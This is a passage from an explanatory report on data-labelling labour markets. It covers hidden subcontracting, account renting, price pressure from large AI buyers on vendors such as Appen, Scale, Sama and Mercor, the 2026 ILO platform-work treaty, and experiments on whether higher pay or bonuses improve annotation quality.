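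Wu and colleagues found that the brokerage companies commonly hid the names of their suppliers and added further tiers. The technology companies had agreed to deal only with the broker and not ask where the work went next. This falls between approved and undisclosed subcontracting, since the buyer has accepted that it won't know. Individual middlemen, known as *chuan chuan*, worked below the brokerage companies, taking orders from other middlemen and passing them to suppliers in smaller cities. One manager said they could always find somewhere cheaper.

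At one broker's subcontractor, pay had fallen to between 1,500 and 3,000 yuan a month (roughly $210 to $420). Wu and colleagues blame longer subcontracting chains. Software had also taken over some of the difficult work, which reduced demand for highly skilled annotators. Wages fell over five years at every type of site, including centres that technology companies ran themselves, so subcontracting can't be the only cause.

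Some technology companies ran their own labelling centres even though outside vendors were often cheaper. They did so mainly for secrecy, because the data a company labels can reveal what it plans to build next. One company reported accuracy of 97–98% at its centres, well above most of its outside vendors. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to closer communication between the company and its annotators. That is plausible, but the company supplied the figures, and its centres may also have had easier work or more stable teams.

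Unstable orders can also lower quality. Sixth Tone reported that workers at rural labelling centres left when work ran out. When orders returned, the centres had to recruit and train again, quality fell, and more work had to be redone. A broker that spreads orders among many suppliers could reduce this instability or make it worse, depending on whether it gives each supplier steady work.

### Missing pay at Humans in the Loop

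Even a vendor that is open about subcontracting can lose track of what reaches the annotators. Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise, gives labelling work to refugees and other people affected by conflict. It hires some annotators directly and reaches others through charities and small firms, mostly in western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues (2025) examined the company with its cooperation and spoke to several of its partners for *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5*.

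The company had a minimum rate of €4 an hour, but one annotator reported losing about a quarter of the promised pay to transaction fees and other deductions. When the company began asking annotators what they actually received, it found that people in some places could be losing up to 40%, which would leave €2.40 an hour at the minimum rate. The deductions were for bank fees, currency conversion and taxes, and international sanctions made payments harder in some countries. Low pay at the end of a chain therefore doesn't prove that someone in the middle is taking a large profit.

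Some annotators never received the form setting out each project's terms, and some couldn't contact the company directly to complain. The company's agreement with its partners required the forms, but nobody checked that annotators received them.

Humans in the Loop raised the minimum to €5 and barred partners from deducting more than 10% for bank and conversion fees, which should leave at least €4.50 before any tax. Partners now get a separate fee equal to 20% of the project's cost. The company also collects signed forms from annotators, gives them a direct contact, and settles any discrepancies before it pays the partner. Every quarter it asks at least 10% of annotators what they were paid.

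That sample is only about 13 people, because the company has about 125 active annotators per quarter. If 25 of them were underpaid, a random sample of 13 would include at least one of the 25 about 95% of the time. If only three were underpaid, it would include at least one of them 28% of the time. The research was also small, with 19 survey responses and six interviews, and it covered working conditions, not the accuracy of the labels. Alyanak and colleagues finished in May 2025, soon after most of the changes, so they couldn't show whether the new rules lasted.

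### How common it is in the clothing industry

The studies of labelling chains don't show how often vendors subcontract without telling the buyer. The best figures come from the clothing industry. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, by Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, uses records from a company that placed orders with factories in several developing countries on behalf of mostly lesser-known North American brands. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, the company began to record which orders went to factories outside its approved list. Its inspectors already visited the place where each order was made, and suppliers told them where the work had gone. Suppliers didn't know that the company was recording this, and faced no penalty.

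Over eight months, 36% of 32,477 orders went to unauthorised factories. In *Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (2021), the same researchers report that 57% of the 226 suppliers never subcontracted without authorisation, 11% always did and the rest did so occasionally. Some insiders called the worst offenders "mock factories", which had passed inspection but made nothing themselves.

| What the researchers compared | Effect on unauthorised subcontracting |
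|---|---|
| Supplier's previous order also went to an unauthorised factory | 87% more likely |
| Price 25% below the usual level | 9% more likely |
| Order from a well-known brand | 22% less likely |

The strongest predictor of whether a factory subcontracted an order was whether it had subcontracted the previous one. Caro and colleagues think this is because factories that have taken on more work than they can handle subcontract several orders in a row. Price mattered much less. Factories that made more than four kinds of product were also more likely than average to subcontract. Rush orders were less likely to go to unauthorised factories than orders with more than two months' notice (24% against 38%), perhaps because rush orders were often for fashion items that informal workshops couldn't make.

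A simple model based on past orders correctly predicted whether a new order would go to an unauthorised factory more than 82% of the time. Guessing "no" for every order would have been right about 64% of the time, so past orders were useful but far from conclusive.

The rate of unauthorised subcontracting in labelling may be far from the 36% found in clothing. Labelling is easier to subcontract than sewing, because a vendor can send photographs to another country in minutes. But annotation software can record who worked on each item, whereas finished clothes carry no such record. The finding about overloaded factories seems more likely to apply to labelling, since a vendor can also win an order too large for its staff. Unauthorised subcontractors aren't always worse. Many unlisted factories in China had higher safety standards than the average workshop in Bangladesh, but lacked the resources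 to get through the approval process.

### The trade in accounts

Account holders subcontract on a much smaller scale. Outlier, a crowdsourcing platform owned by the annotation company Scale AI, pays people according to typical wages in their country, so an account registered in a rich country can be valuable to someone in a poor one. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade these accounts.

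In their first test, one of the reporters posed as a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an account in the supposed resident's name and said he prepared ten such accounts for work each day. The reporter ended the test when the sign-up process asked for photo identification. He also tried to buy an account from another man for $70. The seller asked for $30 more, then another $50, and never handed over the account.

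For the second test, a reporter posed as a Romanian account holder and advertised for someone to do his work for 40% of the earnings. He spoke to six people in Kenya. One called the offer "not bad" but said the owner of a Canadian account was paying him 50%. Another said he coordinated a team of annotators and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters could not check most of these claims, and people in this market have reason to exaggerate their experience.

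The offers make economic sense for both sides. One seller advertised an account that he said paid $35 an hour. At the 40% split, the annotator would get $14 and the account holder $21. The annotator would gain if the same work paid $5 an hour on a Kenyan account, but the platform would pay $35 for work that the annotator was willing to do for $14. The trade would be much less attractive if pay depended less on where people live, although some people would still want accounts because the platform doesn't operate in their country.

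AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that everyone must pass an identity check before starting, and that it uses several technical safeguards, investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary. An American student who worked for Outlier in Germany told the reporters that the company had begun banning far more people.

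The trade involves other platforms too. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. Scale AI's internal documents showed that it had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years, and had barred people in some countries from certain projects. Delivery and ride-hailing accounts are also traded, and Fortune (2025) reports one on sale for as little as $65.

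These investigations show that people try to buy, sell and rent accounts. They don't show how many succeed, because some of the advertisements are scams, as AlgorithmWatch found when it tried to buy an account. They also don't compare the accuracy of work done through rented accounts with that of other work. The person doing the work may be better at it than the account holder, and has a reason to be careful if, as one annotator said, poor work gets accounts suspended.

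Rented accounts can undermine a buyer's checks. If one person uses three accounts, a majority vote among them is no more accurate than that person alone, and the buyer may mistake their close agreement for quality. An account's record may also come from someone who no longer uses it, although new gold questions will test whoever is working now (or the chatbot they are using). Location also matters when a buyer wants to know which answer people in Spain prefer, even if the person renting the account is careful.

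### Disclosure, audits and identity checks

A disclosure clause requires the vendor to name its subcontractors and get approval before changing them, but it only works if the vendor has something to lose by ignoring it. In the earlier example, a vendor earns 2 cents per label by doing careful work itself and 3.6 cents by passing the work on and keeping 30% of the price. On 500,000 labels, the vendor therefore gains an extra $8,000 by subcontracting secretly. If the buyer has a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the penalty must be at least $80,000 to offset that gain, which is more than the $60,000 price of the order. If the chance is one in two, a $16,000 penalty is enough.

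Buyers can reduce the risk of undisclosed subcontracting by asking how many annotators a vendor has. At 640 boxes per person per day, an order for 500,000 boxes in ten working days needs about 78 people. A vendor with 40 will have to subcontract, rush the work or use a model for some of it, and the buyer can ask which before signing. Buyers may learn more from this than from a general promise not to subcontract, since overloaded clothing factories often subcontracted.

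Banning all subcontracting is probably a mistake, because it would rule out useful local firms and give vendors that need those firms a reason to hide them. A quick approval process would avoid some of these problems and let the buyer send corrections directly to the labellers. Runyon (2025), in *Human Layer of AI*, advises buyers to map every tier, document how second- and third-tier suppliers protect their workers, and share the cost of audits. Outsiders can do little of this, partly because some large buyers won't name their vendors. Amazon, Google and Meta refused to do so in 2025, according to SOMO.

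An audit clause lets the buyer inspect records and talk to annotators. Caro and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Plambeck and Taylor in which more auditing can backfire, because a supplier that can easily hide a subcontractor may respond by hiding it better. Humans in the Loop found the missing pay by asking annotators directly. This works best when annotators can answer without their employer seeing, and it is harder when the buyer doesn't know the annotators exist.

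Identity checks meant to catch rented accounts can also flag honest workers. Suppose 5% of a platform's 10,000 accounts are rented, and a check flags 80% of those and 2% of the others. It will flag 400 rented accounts and 190 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts will belong to honest workers. If the platform closes flagged accounts without hearing appeals, or withholds pay for finished work, these workers can lose their accounts or earnings by mistake.

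In Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding...*, five people who had worked on OpenAI projects through the platform Handshake AI said it had suspended their accounts without warning, and four said it hadn't paid them for their work. Handshake told one of them that the account had broken at least one of three rules, on credentials, unusually slow work and working outside the United States. The article doesn't establish whether the suspensions were mistakes.

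### What EU law requires

For now, the law gives buyers little reason to look beyond their direct suppliers. The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to identify and address harm to workers and the environment, including at indirect suppliers. Under changes that EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025, it will apply only to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. They won't have to comply until July 2029.

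Ahmad's *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (2026) argues that existing due-diligence laws apply only partly to AI companies and have reached only direct suppliers. *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), a study by the German development agency GIZ, finds that splitting data work among firms in many countries makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. The directive may eventually push the largest buyers to find out who labels their data, but most start-ups are too small to be covered. It also protects workers rather than the accuracy of labels, so a vendor that secretly used well-paid but careless subcontractors would break its contract with the buyer but not necessarily this law.

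## Price pressure from large buyers and moves to cheaper countries

Even a vendor that employs all its annotators directly may cut their pay when its largest client demands a lower price. Researchers and campaigners often call the result a race to the bottom, in which each price cut forces another. This is likely when a few buyers place most of the orders, many vendors can do the same work, buyers can move orders to another country within weeks, and annotators have few better job options.

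### How a discount reaches annotators

Suppose a vendor has annual revenue of $100 million. It pays annotators $60 million and spends $30 million on fixed costs such as offices, software and managers, which leaves a profit of $10 million. A client that supplies 30% of the revenue asks for a 20% discount. Agreeing would reduce the vendor's profit to $4 million. Losing the client would remove $30 million of revenue but only $18 million of annotators' pay, so the vendor would lose $2 million a year until it cut its fixed costs or found new orders. If a client that supplies 1% of the revenue asked for the same discount, the vendor could afford to refuse, because losing that client would reduce its profit by only $400,000 a year.

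If the vendor gives the large client its discount, it has to cut $6 million from its costs to keep its profit. It pays annotators $18 million for this client's work, so taking the full amount from them would cut their pay by a third. Rival vendors must then match the new price or risk losing orders. Some may manage this with better software or fewer managers, without cutting annotators' pay. Others will cut pay too, or move the work to a country with lower wages.

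Simple tasks are the easiest to move to a cheaper country because the vendor recovers the cost of training new annotators sooner. Suppose an annotator costs $3 an hour in one country and $2 in another, and needs 80 hours of paid training. The training costs $160, which the vendor recovers after 160 hours of work, or about four weeks. If the task took 1,000 hours to learn, the vendor would need another 2,000 hours of work to recover the cost. Training and recovery would together take about a year and a half, but annotators at the Indian companies that Wang and colleagues studied typically left after 12 to 18 months.

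### A few buyers and hundreds of vendors

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 outside suppliers of data work, according to a list in Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Silva compiled it in 2026 for SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies. Amazon appeared to use 18 of the suppliers, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The list relies on public sources such as news reports and union statements, so it is probably incomplete. Buyers have many other suppliers to choose from, since the business database Crunchbase lists almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling.

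Vendors depend much more on individual clients. Silva found cases in which a single client supplied between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue, though these vendors may not be typical. In the example above, losing a client that supplied 14% of revenue would leave the vendor with a $4.4 million profit, while losing one that supplied 48% would leave it with a $9.2 million loss. TELUS, a Canadian company that sells data work, lists "client consolidation" and the loss of major contracts as business risks, and notes that clients may push for lower prices.

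### Google's contract with Appen

The annotation company Appen supplied American annotators who helped train Google's AI model, now called Gemini. The annotators complained about their pay and organised with support from the Alphabet Workers Union, and in 2023 their pay rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later Google ended the contract, which had provided about 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen responded by cutting $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 of its own staff. Silva could not establish how many freelance annotators lost work.

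Google told the Guardian that it had ended the contract to improve efficiency and would transfer the work to new suppliers. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that Google left after the annotators demanded higher pay, but the sequence doesn't show that the raise caused the decision. A 45% pay rise could have made Appen look expensive, but "efficiency" could also mean faster work, fewer mistakes or fewer vendors to manage. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know what Google paid the new suppliers and whether it also dropped vendors whose annotators had received no raise.

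Appen's loss of its Google contract a year after a pay rise may discourage other vendors from raising pay, even if the rise had nothing to do with Google's decision.

### How image labelling moved to Venezuela

Venezuela's economy collapsed just as carmakers began to need huge amounts of labelled video. According to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), German companies such as Volkswagen and BMW invested heavily in self-driving cars, and by 2017 carmakers wanted labels at least 99% accurate. Mechanical Turk couldn't guarantee this, so the orders went to specialised platforms that supervised annotators more closely. Many Venezuelans were well educated, had internet access and urgently needed income. By mid-2018 an estimated 200,000 of them had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up three-quarters of each platform's workforce.

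Scale AI began with annotators in the Philippines and Kenya, and followed its competitors into Venezuela in 2019. In early 2020 it promoted an invitation-only programme called Remotasks Plus, which offered training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. A few months later Scale stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week in the programme. It cut the bonuses at the start of 2021, and in April it closed the programme and returned everyone to its ordinary platform, Remotasks, telling annotators that the programme had been an experiment. A Scale executive said that Venezuelans earned an average of just over 90 cents an hour. A reporter who signed up from Venezuela earned 11 cents in two hours, though that time included a tutorial.

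Annotators can also lose income when rates stay the same. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who had moved to Colombia, used to average $70 a week on Appen. As more people joined the platform and tasks became scarce, she made $6 to $8 in some weeks. An occasional well-paid task could still bring $300 in a few hours. She installed a browser extension that sounded an alarm when a task appeared, and left it on while she slept.

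Scale later recruited in many other countries and ran training sessions in Nairobi. Annotators in North Africa said Scale had cut their pay by more than a third within months. The company replied that it had brought the project's rates into line with similar ones. Venezuela's share of visits to Remotasks fell, although growth elsewhere would reduce that share even if no Venezuelan lost work. The investigation gives good evidence that platforms recruited in poor countries and that pay and conditions later worsened. But it doesn't compare the prices clients paid over time, so it can't show whether buyers forced these cuts or Scale kept more of the money.

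### How little annotators respond to lower pay

Even small buyers can have power over pay. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the labour supply elasticity on Mechanical Turk is about 0.1, which means that a 10% pay cut reduces the amount of work people offer by only about 1%. The paper found this both in a large set of tasks posted on the platform and in a separate reanalysis of five experiments that had assigned rates of pay at random. Economists would normally expect a buyer that cuts its rates to lose most of its annotators in a market like this, where they can choose among many buyers and switch easily between tasks.

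At that elasticity, a buyer that gets 10,000 labels at 5 cents each would still get about 9,780 at 4 cents, and its bill would fall from $500 to $391. The standard formula for the most profitable rate is:

pay = value of the work to the buyer × elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity)

If a label is worth 11 cents to the buyer and the elasticity is 0.1, the buyer profits most by paying 1 cent per label. If the elasticity were 2, the most profitable rate would be about 7.3 cents.

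Buyers often have good reasons to pay more than this formula implies. They may need the work quickly, want to attract careful people or think that 1 cent is unfair. The elasticity measures only how annotators respond to one buyer's rate, and low rates across the whole platform could drive away many more people over several years. Still, the result could explain low pay even without adverse selection, because a buyer that knows an annotator is careful may still pay her badly if she is unlikely to leave.

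### Sama's promise of a living wage

Sama, the San Francisco company that labelled text for OpenAI, was supposed to show that data work could lift people out of poverty. It hired people from poor areas in Kenya and Uganda and promised them a living wage, enough to give a worker and her family a decent standard of living. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) visited three of its centres that spring for *The poverty of ethical AI* and interviewed 46 workers and managers. Sama arranged most of these interviews, so the researchers also spoke to current and former employees whom the company hadn't chosen.

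Sama's staff calculated the living wage each year, and for 2022 they put it at about $201 a month in Kenya and $220 in the Ugandan city of Gulu. Kenyan annotators reported base pay of $146 to $205, and Ugandans on the lowest pay scale reported $167 to $215. A senior manager said everyone reached the benchmark once bonuses and benefits were included. Another thought Sama paid 10–15% more than similar employers. In an earlier three-year trial, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that people who received training and a job with Sama earned 40% more on average than those who did not.

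Sama passed much of the uncertainty about orders on to its annotators. Most of those interviewed had contracts of one to three months, and some had contracts as short as a week. When a project shrank, they waited "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months. Managers said that at any time the company might have 40,000 applicants, 2,000 people who had completed its introductory training and another 1,000 on the bench. Annotators who missed their targets sometimes worked an extra hour unpaid or came in on Saturday. Many managers believed clients would demand this kind of discipline and leave if work was slow or poor.

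After the researchers presented their findings, Sama raised everyone's base pay to the living wage and made 12-month contracts standard. Its Fairwork score rose from 0 to 5 out of 10 between August and December 2023. An annotator who had started on $146 would have needed a raise of about 37% to reach the 2022 benchmark, so higher pay was possible despite competition. Sama may have been better able to raise pay than its rivals, because managers said two of its main investors would accept lower profits and wait longer for them. The researchers don't say whether clients, investors or managers paid for the improvements.

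MIT Technology Review reports that during the pandemic, some other vendors that had promised good conditions cut wages and lengthened hours as clients reduced their budgets and more people sought the work.

### Pay cuts and cancelled projects since 2024

Scale AI was ending projects abruptly even before it lost its largest clients. In *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors*, Ettinger describes how the company dropped more than 1,000 people by email, some of whom said they lost access while typing. Scale attributed the cuts to a "shift in business strategy" and said they affected only people on project-based work.

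In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion. Google, which reportedly supplied about 20% of Scale's revenue, planned to leave, and *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Fortune, 2025) reported that OpenAI was winding down its orders too. Clients reportedly worried that Meta would learn about their plans, so they were not leaving for a cheaper vendor. In July Scale cut 200 employees and 500 contractors, according to *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025), which shows how quickly a vendor's workforce can shrink when a few clients leave.

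In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, five current and former annotators described lower pay, long unpaid training and less work at Scale. Many annotators were leaving, and activity in Outlier's main chatroom had fallen sharply. Scale told SOMO that no evidence linked Meta's investment to annotators' earnings or opportunities.

The clearest recent pay cut was at Mercor, which in November 2025 ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, and offered some of them work on a similar project called Nova. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the rate fell from $21 to $16 an hour. Forbes spoke to five former Musen workers, who had reviewed video and audio from Instagram and Facebook. Mercor said it ended the project because of "project scope changes". In Business Insider's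 *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, a spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but wouldn't say which details were wrong.

According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, the offer email linked Nova's lower rate to steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. Someone who had worked 20 hours a week on Musen would need just over 26 hours on Nova to earn the same $420. The reports don't show whether Meta paid Mercor less for Nova, so either company could have gained from the lower rate.

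Cancellations have also affected better-paid work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, describes Katya, an unemployed writer who saw an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and later joined a Mercor project. She wrote example answers for a chatbot and criteria for grading them. The project paused after two days, and a few days later a manager announced that it was cancelled. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

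### Why some experts still earn more

Competition to offer the lowest price doesn't extend to work that few people can do. Besides the $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, PYMNTS lists advertisements from October 2026 for physicists at $170 an hour and software engineers at up to $120. A vendor that needs an expert in condensed matter physics can't just recruit wherever wages are lowest, because there may be few suitable people anywhere and most already have jobs. The advertisements cover a single month, so they don't show whether physicists' pay is rising. But as developers order more expert work, a larger share of labelling work pays far more than drawing boxes does.

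A professional qualification doesn't guarantee high pay. In the December count by AITraining.jobs, median advertised rates for medicine and nursing roles ranged from $37 an hour at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the medians ranged from $24 at Volga Partners, only $3 more than Musen had paid, to $300 at Surge AI. The roles may differ in difficulty, but the low rates suggest that some vendors can recruit professionals at rates close to those for general work.

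Professionals who need the money can't easily hold out for a better rate. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work. If more of them compete for the same tasks, expert pay could fall too.

### When lower pay also lowers quality

Falling pay doesn't prove that labels are getting worse. The move to Venezuela began when carmakers wanted greater accuracy, and it brought well-educated people into labelling. Managers in Gulu preferred graduates because they learned faster, even though Sama's purpose was to help people with few opportunities. In a weak job market, a vendor may be able to hire better annotators without raising pay. Experiments can test whether the same annotators become more accurate when they earn more.

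Lower pay can reduce quality by making experienced annotators leave. In the earlier example, annotators mislabelled 8% of items in their first month and 3% after that. If a third of an experienced team leaves because of a pay cut and the vendor replaces them immediately, the team's error rate will rise from 3% to about 4.7% for a month. If the buyer cancels the project and gives the work to an entirely new team, the rate will be 8% for the first month. A buyer that used a new team for a different one-month project every month would always have an 8% error rate, even if it paid well.

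A lower rate per task also gives annotators a reason to hurry. If the rate in the earlier example fell from 4 cents a box to 3, an annotator would have to finish each box in about 34 seconds instead of 45 to earn the same. Her checking time would fall from 15 seconds to less than four. An hourly pay cut like Mercor's doesn't create this pressure by itself, though annotators may work longer hours to make up the money and become tired. MIT Technology Review interviewed a Kenyan woman who labelled data full time during the day, then worked on Remotasks from 3 a.m. until morning because her wages no longer supported her child.

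Dias found that low pay and haste affected the work of Brazilians who checked facts in social media posts for Meta through Appen. They earned about 10 cents a post and had to complete 40 an hour. Many posts dealt with politics or the recent floods. Under this pressure, and without adequate guidelines, the annotators often asked ChatGPT to help classify the posts. A buyer that wants independent human judgements would then be paying for a chatbot's answers. Dias didn't compare their accuracy with that of better-paid annotators, so the size of any loss in quality is unknown.

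### Wage floors

If annotators rarely leave when pay falls, a minimum rate can raise their pay without reducing the amount of work. Suppose a buyer pays 4 cents for a label worth 11 cents and gets 100,000 labels a week, a gain of $7,000. The government then sets a minimum of 8 cents. At the elasticity Dube and colleagues found, slightly more people would offer to work, and the buyer would get about 107,000 labels. Its weekly gain would fall to about $3,200, but it would keep ordering because it would still profit. But if annotators in another country would supply 100,000 labels a week at 5 cents each, the buyer could move there and gain $6,000 a week instead. A national wage floor therefore works best when the buyer can't easily move.

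Some governments have extended pay protection to self-employed platform workers. Subasinghe's *Making Gig Work Pay* gives Australia, France, New York City and British Columbia as examples. These measures mainly benefit drivers and couriers, whose work companies can't move to another country as they can with annotation.

An international standard could reduce the gain from moving labelling work to cheaper countries. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, and the treaty covers online work such as data labelling. The United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained. Negotiators ran out of time to finish a separate recommendation with more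 detailed guidance.

The treaty is weaker on pay than on most other matters. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries to ensure that platform workers who count as employees receive at least the applicable minimum wage. For other workers, including the many annotators who work as independent contractors on crowdsourcing platforms, governments only have to consider a similar rule. WageIndicator's *Platform workers and pay* criticised this division in an earlier draft of the treaty, but it remains in the final text. Countries must also ensure that platforms classify workers correctly, based mainly on how they work and are paid, so some contractors could become employees. Subasinghe, a lawyer for an international transport union, expects this to help millions of people, but Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection*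 (2026) notes that governments have considerable room to interpret the rule.

All platform workers, employees or not, would gain the right to full and timely payment. Platforms would have to explain deductions and, on request, review automated decisions to withhold pay or close accounts. That could help annotators whose accounts were wrongly flagged by an identity check. It would do little for someone like Katya, because a manager could still cancel a project for business reasons.

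The treaty takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027. BWI's *Mauritius* reports that in September unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* confirms that the treaty will bind only countries that ratify it. Those countries must apply it to platforms operating there and to people working there, so an American vendor with annotators in Kenya could be covered if Kenya ratified. An annotation company that assigns work through managers might fall outside the treaty, because the treaty's definition of a platform requires automated decision-making.

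Even if many countries ratified the treaty, it wouldn't create a single international wage. Under the treaty, the law of the country where people work should preferably govern their terms, and minimum wages differ greatly between countries. Appen already adjusted its rates to the local minimum wage, according to its chief technology officer. A buyer could still save money by moving work from one country that obeys the treaty to another.

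A buyer can avoid this problem by setting a minimum hourly rate for annotators in its contracts, wherever they live. In the first example, annotators' pay made up 60% of the vendor's price, so a 20% raise would add 12% to the price if the vendor passed on only the extra wages. Muldoon and colleagues found that some of the better conditions at Sama had come from clients' requests. The buyer would still need to ask annotators what they are paid, as Humans in the Loop does.

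## Does paying more produce better labels?

Raising annotators' pay may improve labels by attracting more careful people or by persuading existing annotators to take more care. Experiments have found some evidence for both, but the effects are mostly small and depend heavily on the task. How a supplier organises the work seems to matter more for quality than what it charges.

### More money, more work

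Mason and Watts (2009) asked people to sort traffic-camera pictures taken two seconds apart into chronological order, which is hard when the cars are barely moving. They assigned each person to one of three pay rates without telling anyone. The Penn Gazette's *The "Dark Matter" of Social Interaction* reports a lecture in which Watts described the results. People who earned more did more work, but no more accurately, and a bonus for accuracy had no measurable effect. People who were already doing badly handed in more bad work. Mason and Watts suggested that better-paid people also came to think their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them.

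*The online laboratory* (Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser, 2011) also found that people in an online labour market are willing to do more work when the pay is higher. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes an experiment on analysing information during disasters in which higher pay did not always bring more or better work and made labels less accurate. That result deserves less weight because the researchers had trouble recruiting enough people and had to change the experiment's purpose.

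If accuracy stays the same, a buyer that raises its rate from 4 cents a label to 6 pays 50% more for the same labels but gets them sooner. A buyer with a deadline may still want to do this.

### Bonuses for accurate work

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tried to explain why money improved quality in some experiments but not in others. They paid a thousand people on Mechanical Turk 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, into which they had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Some people received only the 50 cents, some received an extra dollar however well they did, and some received the extra dollar only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other proofreaders had found.

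With either kind of extra pay, people found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those who received only 50 cents. The conditional bonus was cheaper because not everyone earned it. It cost an average of 47 cents per person, or about 36 cents per extra mistake found, compared with 77 cents per extra mistake when everyone got the dollar.

Even 36 cents may be poor value. For about the same money, the buyer could have had two people proofread each article at 50 cents each. If each independently found half of the 20 mistakes, they would find 15 between them on average, five more than one person would. In practice, proofreaders probably miss many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still easily be more than 1.3 mistakes.

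In a follow-up with 451 people, the size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. A 5-cent bonus did not improve the work, but people found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus. They did about equally well when they had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes others had found, though a target of 100% brought no significant improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

Ho and colleagues use this to explain two earlier failures. One experiment offered a bonus of only 3 cents on a 30-cent task. Another compared bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on a 1-cent task and found no difference, but even the smallest bonus was four times the basic pay, and nobody worked without a bonus. They also cite an experiment in which Gneezy and Rustichini gave students fifty IQ-test questions. A large enough bonus for correct answers raised scores, while a very small one lowered them compared with no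 bonus.

It is harder to explain why the unconditional dollar improved the proofreaders' work when higher pay had not improved quality in Mason and Watts's study. Ho and colleagues think people on Mechanical Turk treat all pay as conditional, because a buyer can reject their work and damage their approval rating. Among people without a bonus, those promised payment for finding at least one mistake found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those given no such promise. On this view, a higher rate makes people more careful because they would lose more if their work were rejected. It would have less effect on an easy task, or on one whose instructions make clear how much work is enough.

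### Tasks where effort makes a difference

Ho and colleagues then tried the same kind of bonus on other tasks. They suspected it would help only where trying harder improves the result, and they used time spent as a rough measure of effort.

| Task | People | Did those who took longer do better? | Effect of a $1 bonus for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes per extra minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
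| Comparing 20 pairs of pictures for differences | 800 invited | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers per extra minute | Better than all other groups |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No | No significant effect |
| Transcribing short recordings of people with heavy accents | 400 | No | No significant effect |

For handwriting, people without a bonus were already 95.2% accurate, so they had little room to improve. There was more room to improve on the recordings, where accuracy was only 75.4%, but people probably couldn't make out the words however hard they listened.

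This agrees with a review by Camerer and Hogarth of 74 papers on laboratory experiments, which found that payment for performance helped on tasks where more effort leads to better results. To find out whether a task is of this kind, Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay and seeing whether the people who take longer are more accurate. The test isn't conclusive, since slower people may be more careful by nature, and the researchers checked it on only four tasks.

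A bonus would probably help annotators fit boxes tightly round pedestrians, since they can see a loose edge and fix it. It would help them much less if they didn't know whether the buyer counts a man wheeling a bicycle as a pedestrian.

### Paying people to predict or match other answers

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen ways of motivating people on Mechanical Turk. People did best when asked to think about how others would answer, with their pay tied to it. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), this scheme and one that cut people's pay for disagreeing with others each added almost half a correct answer to an average of 2.08. Purely social or psychological appeals had no measurable effect.

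A gain of nearly a quarter from such small sums is impressive, but when annotators are paid for agreeing with each other, one who reads the guideline correctly loses money if most others misread it. This could make systematic label errors worse.

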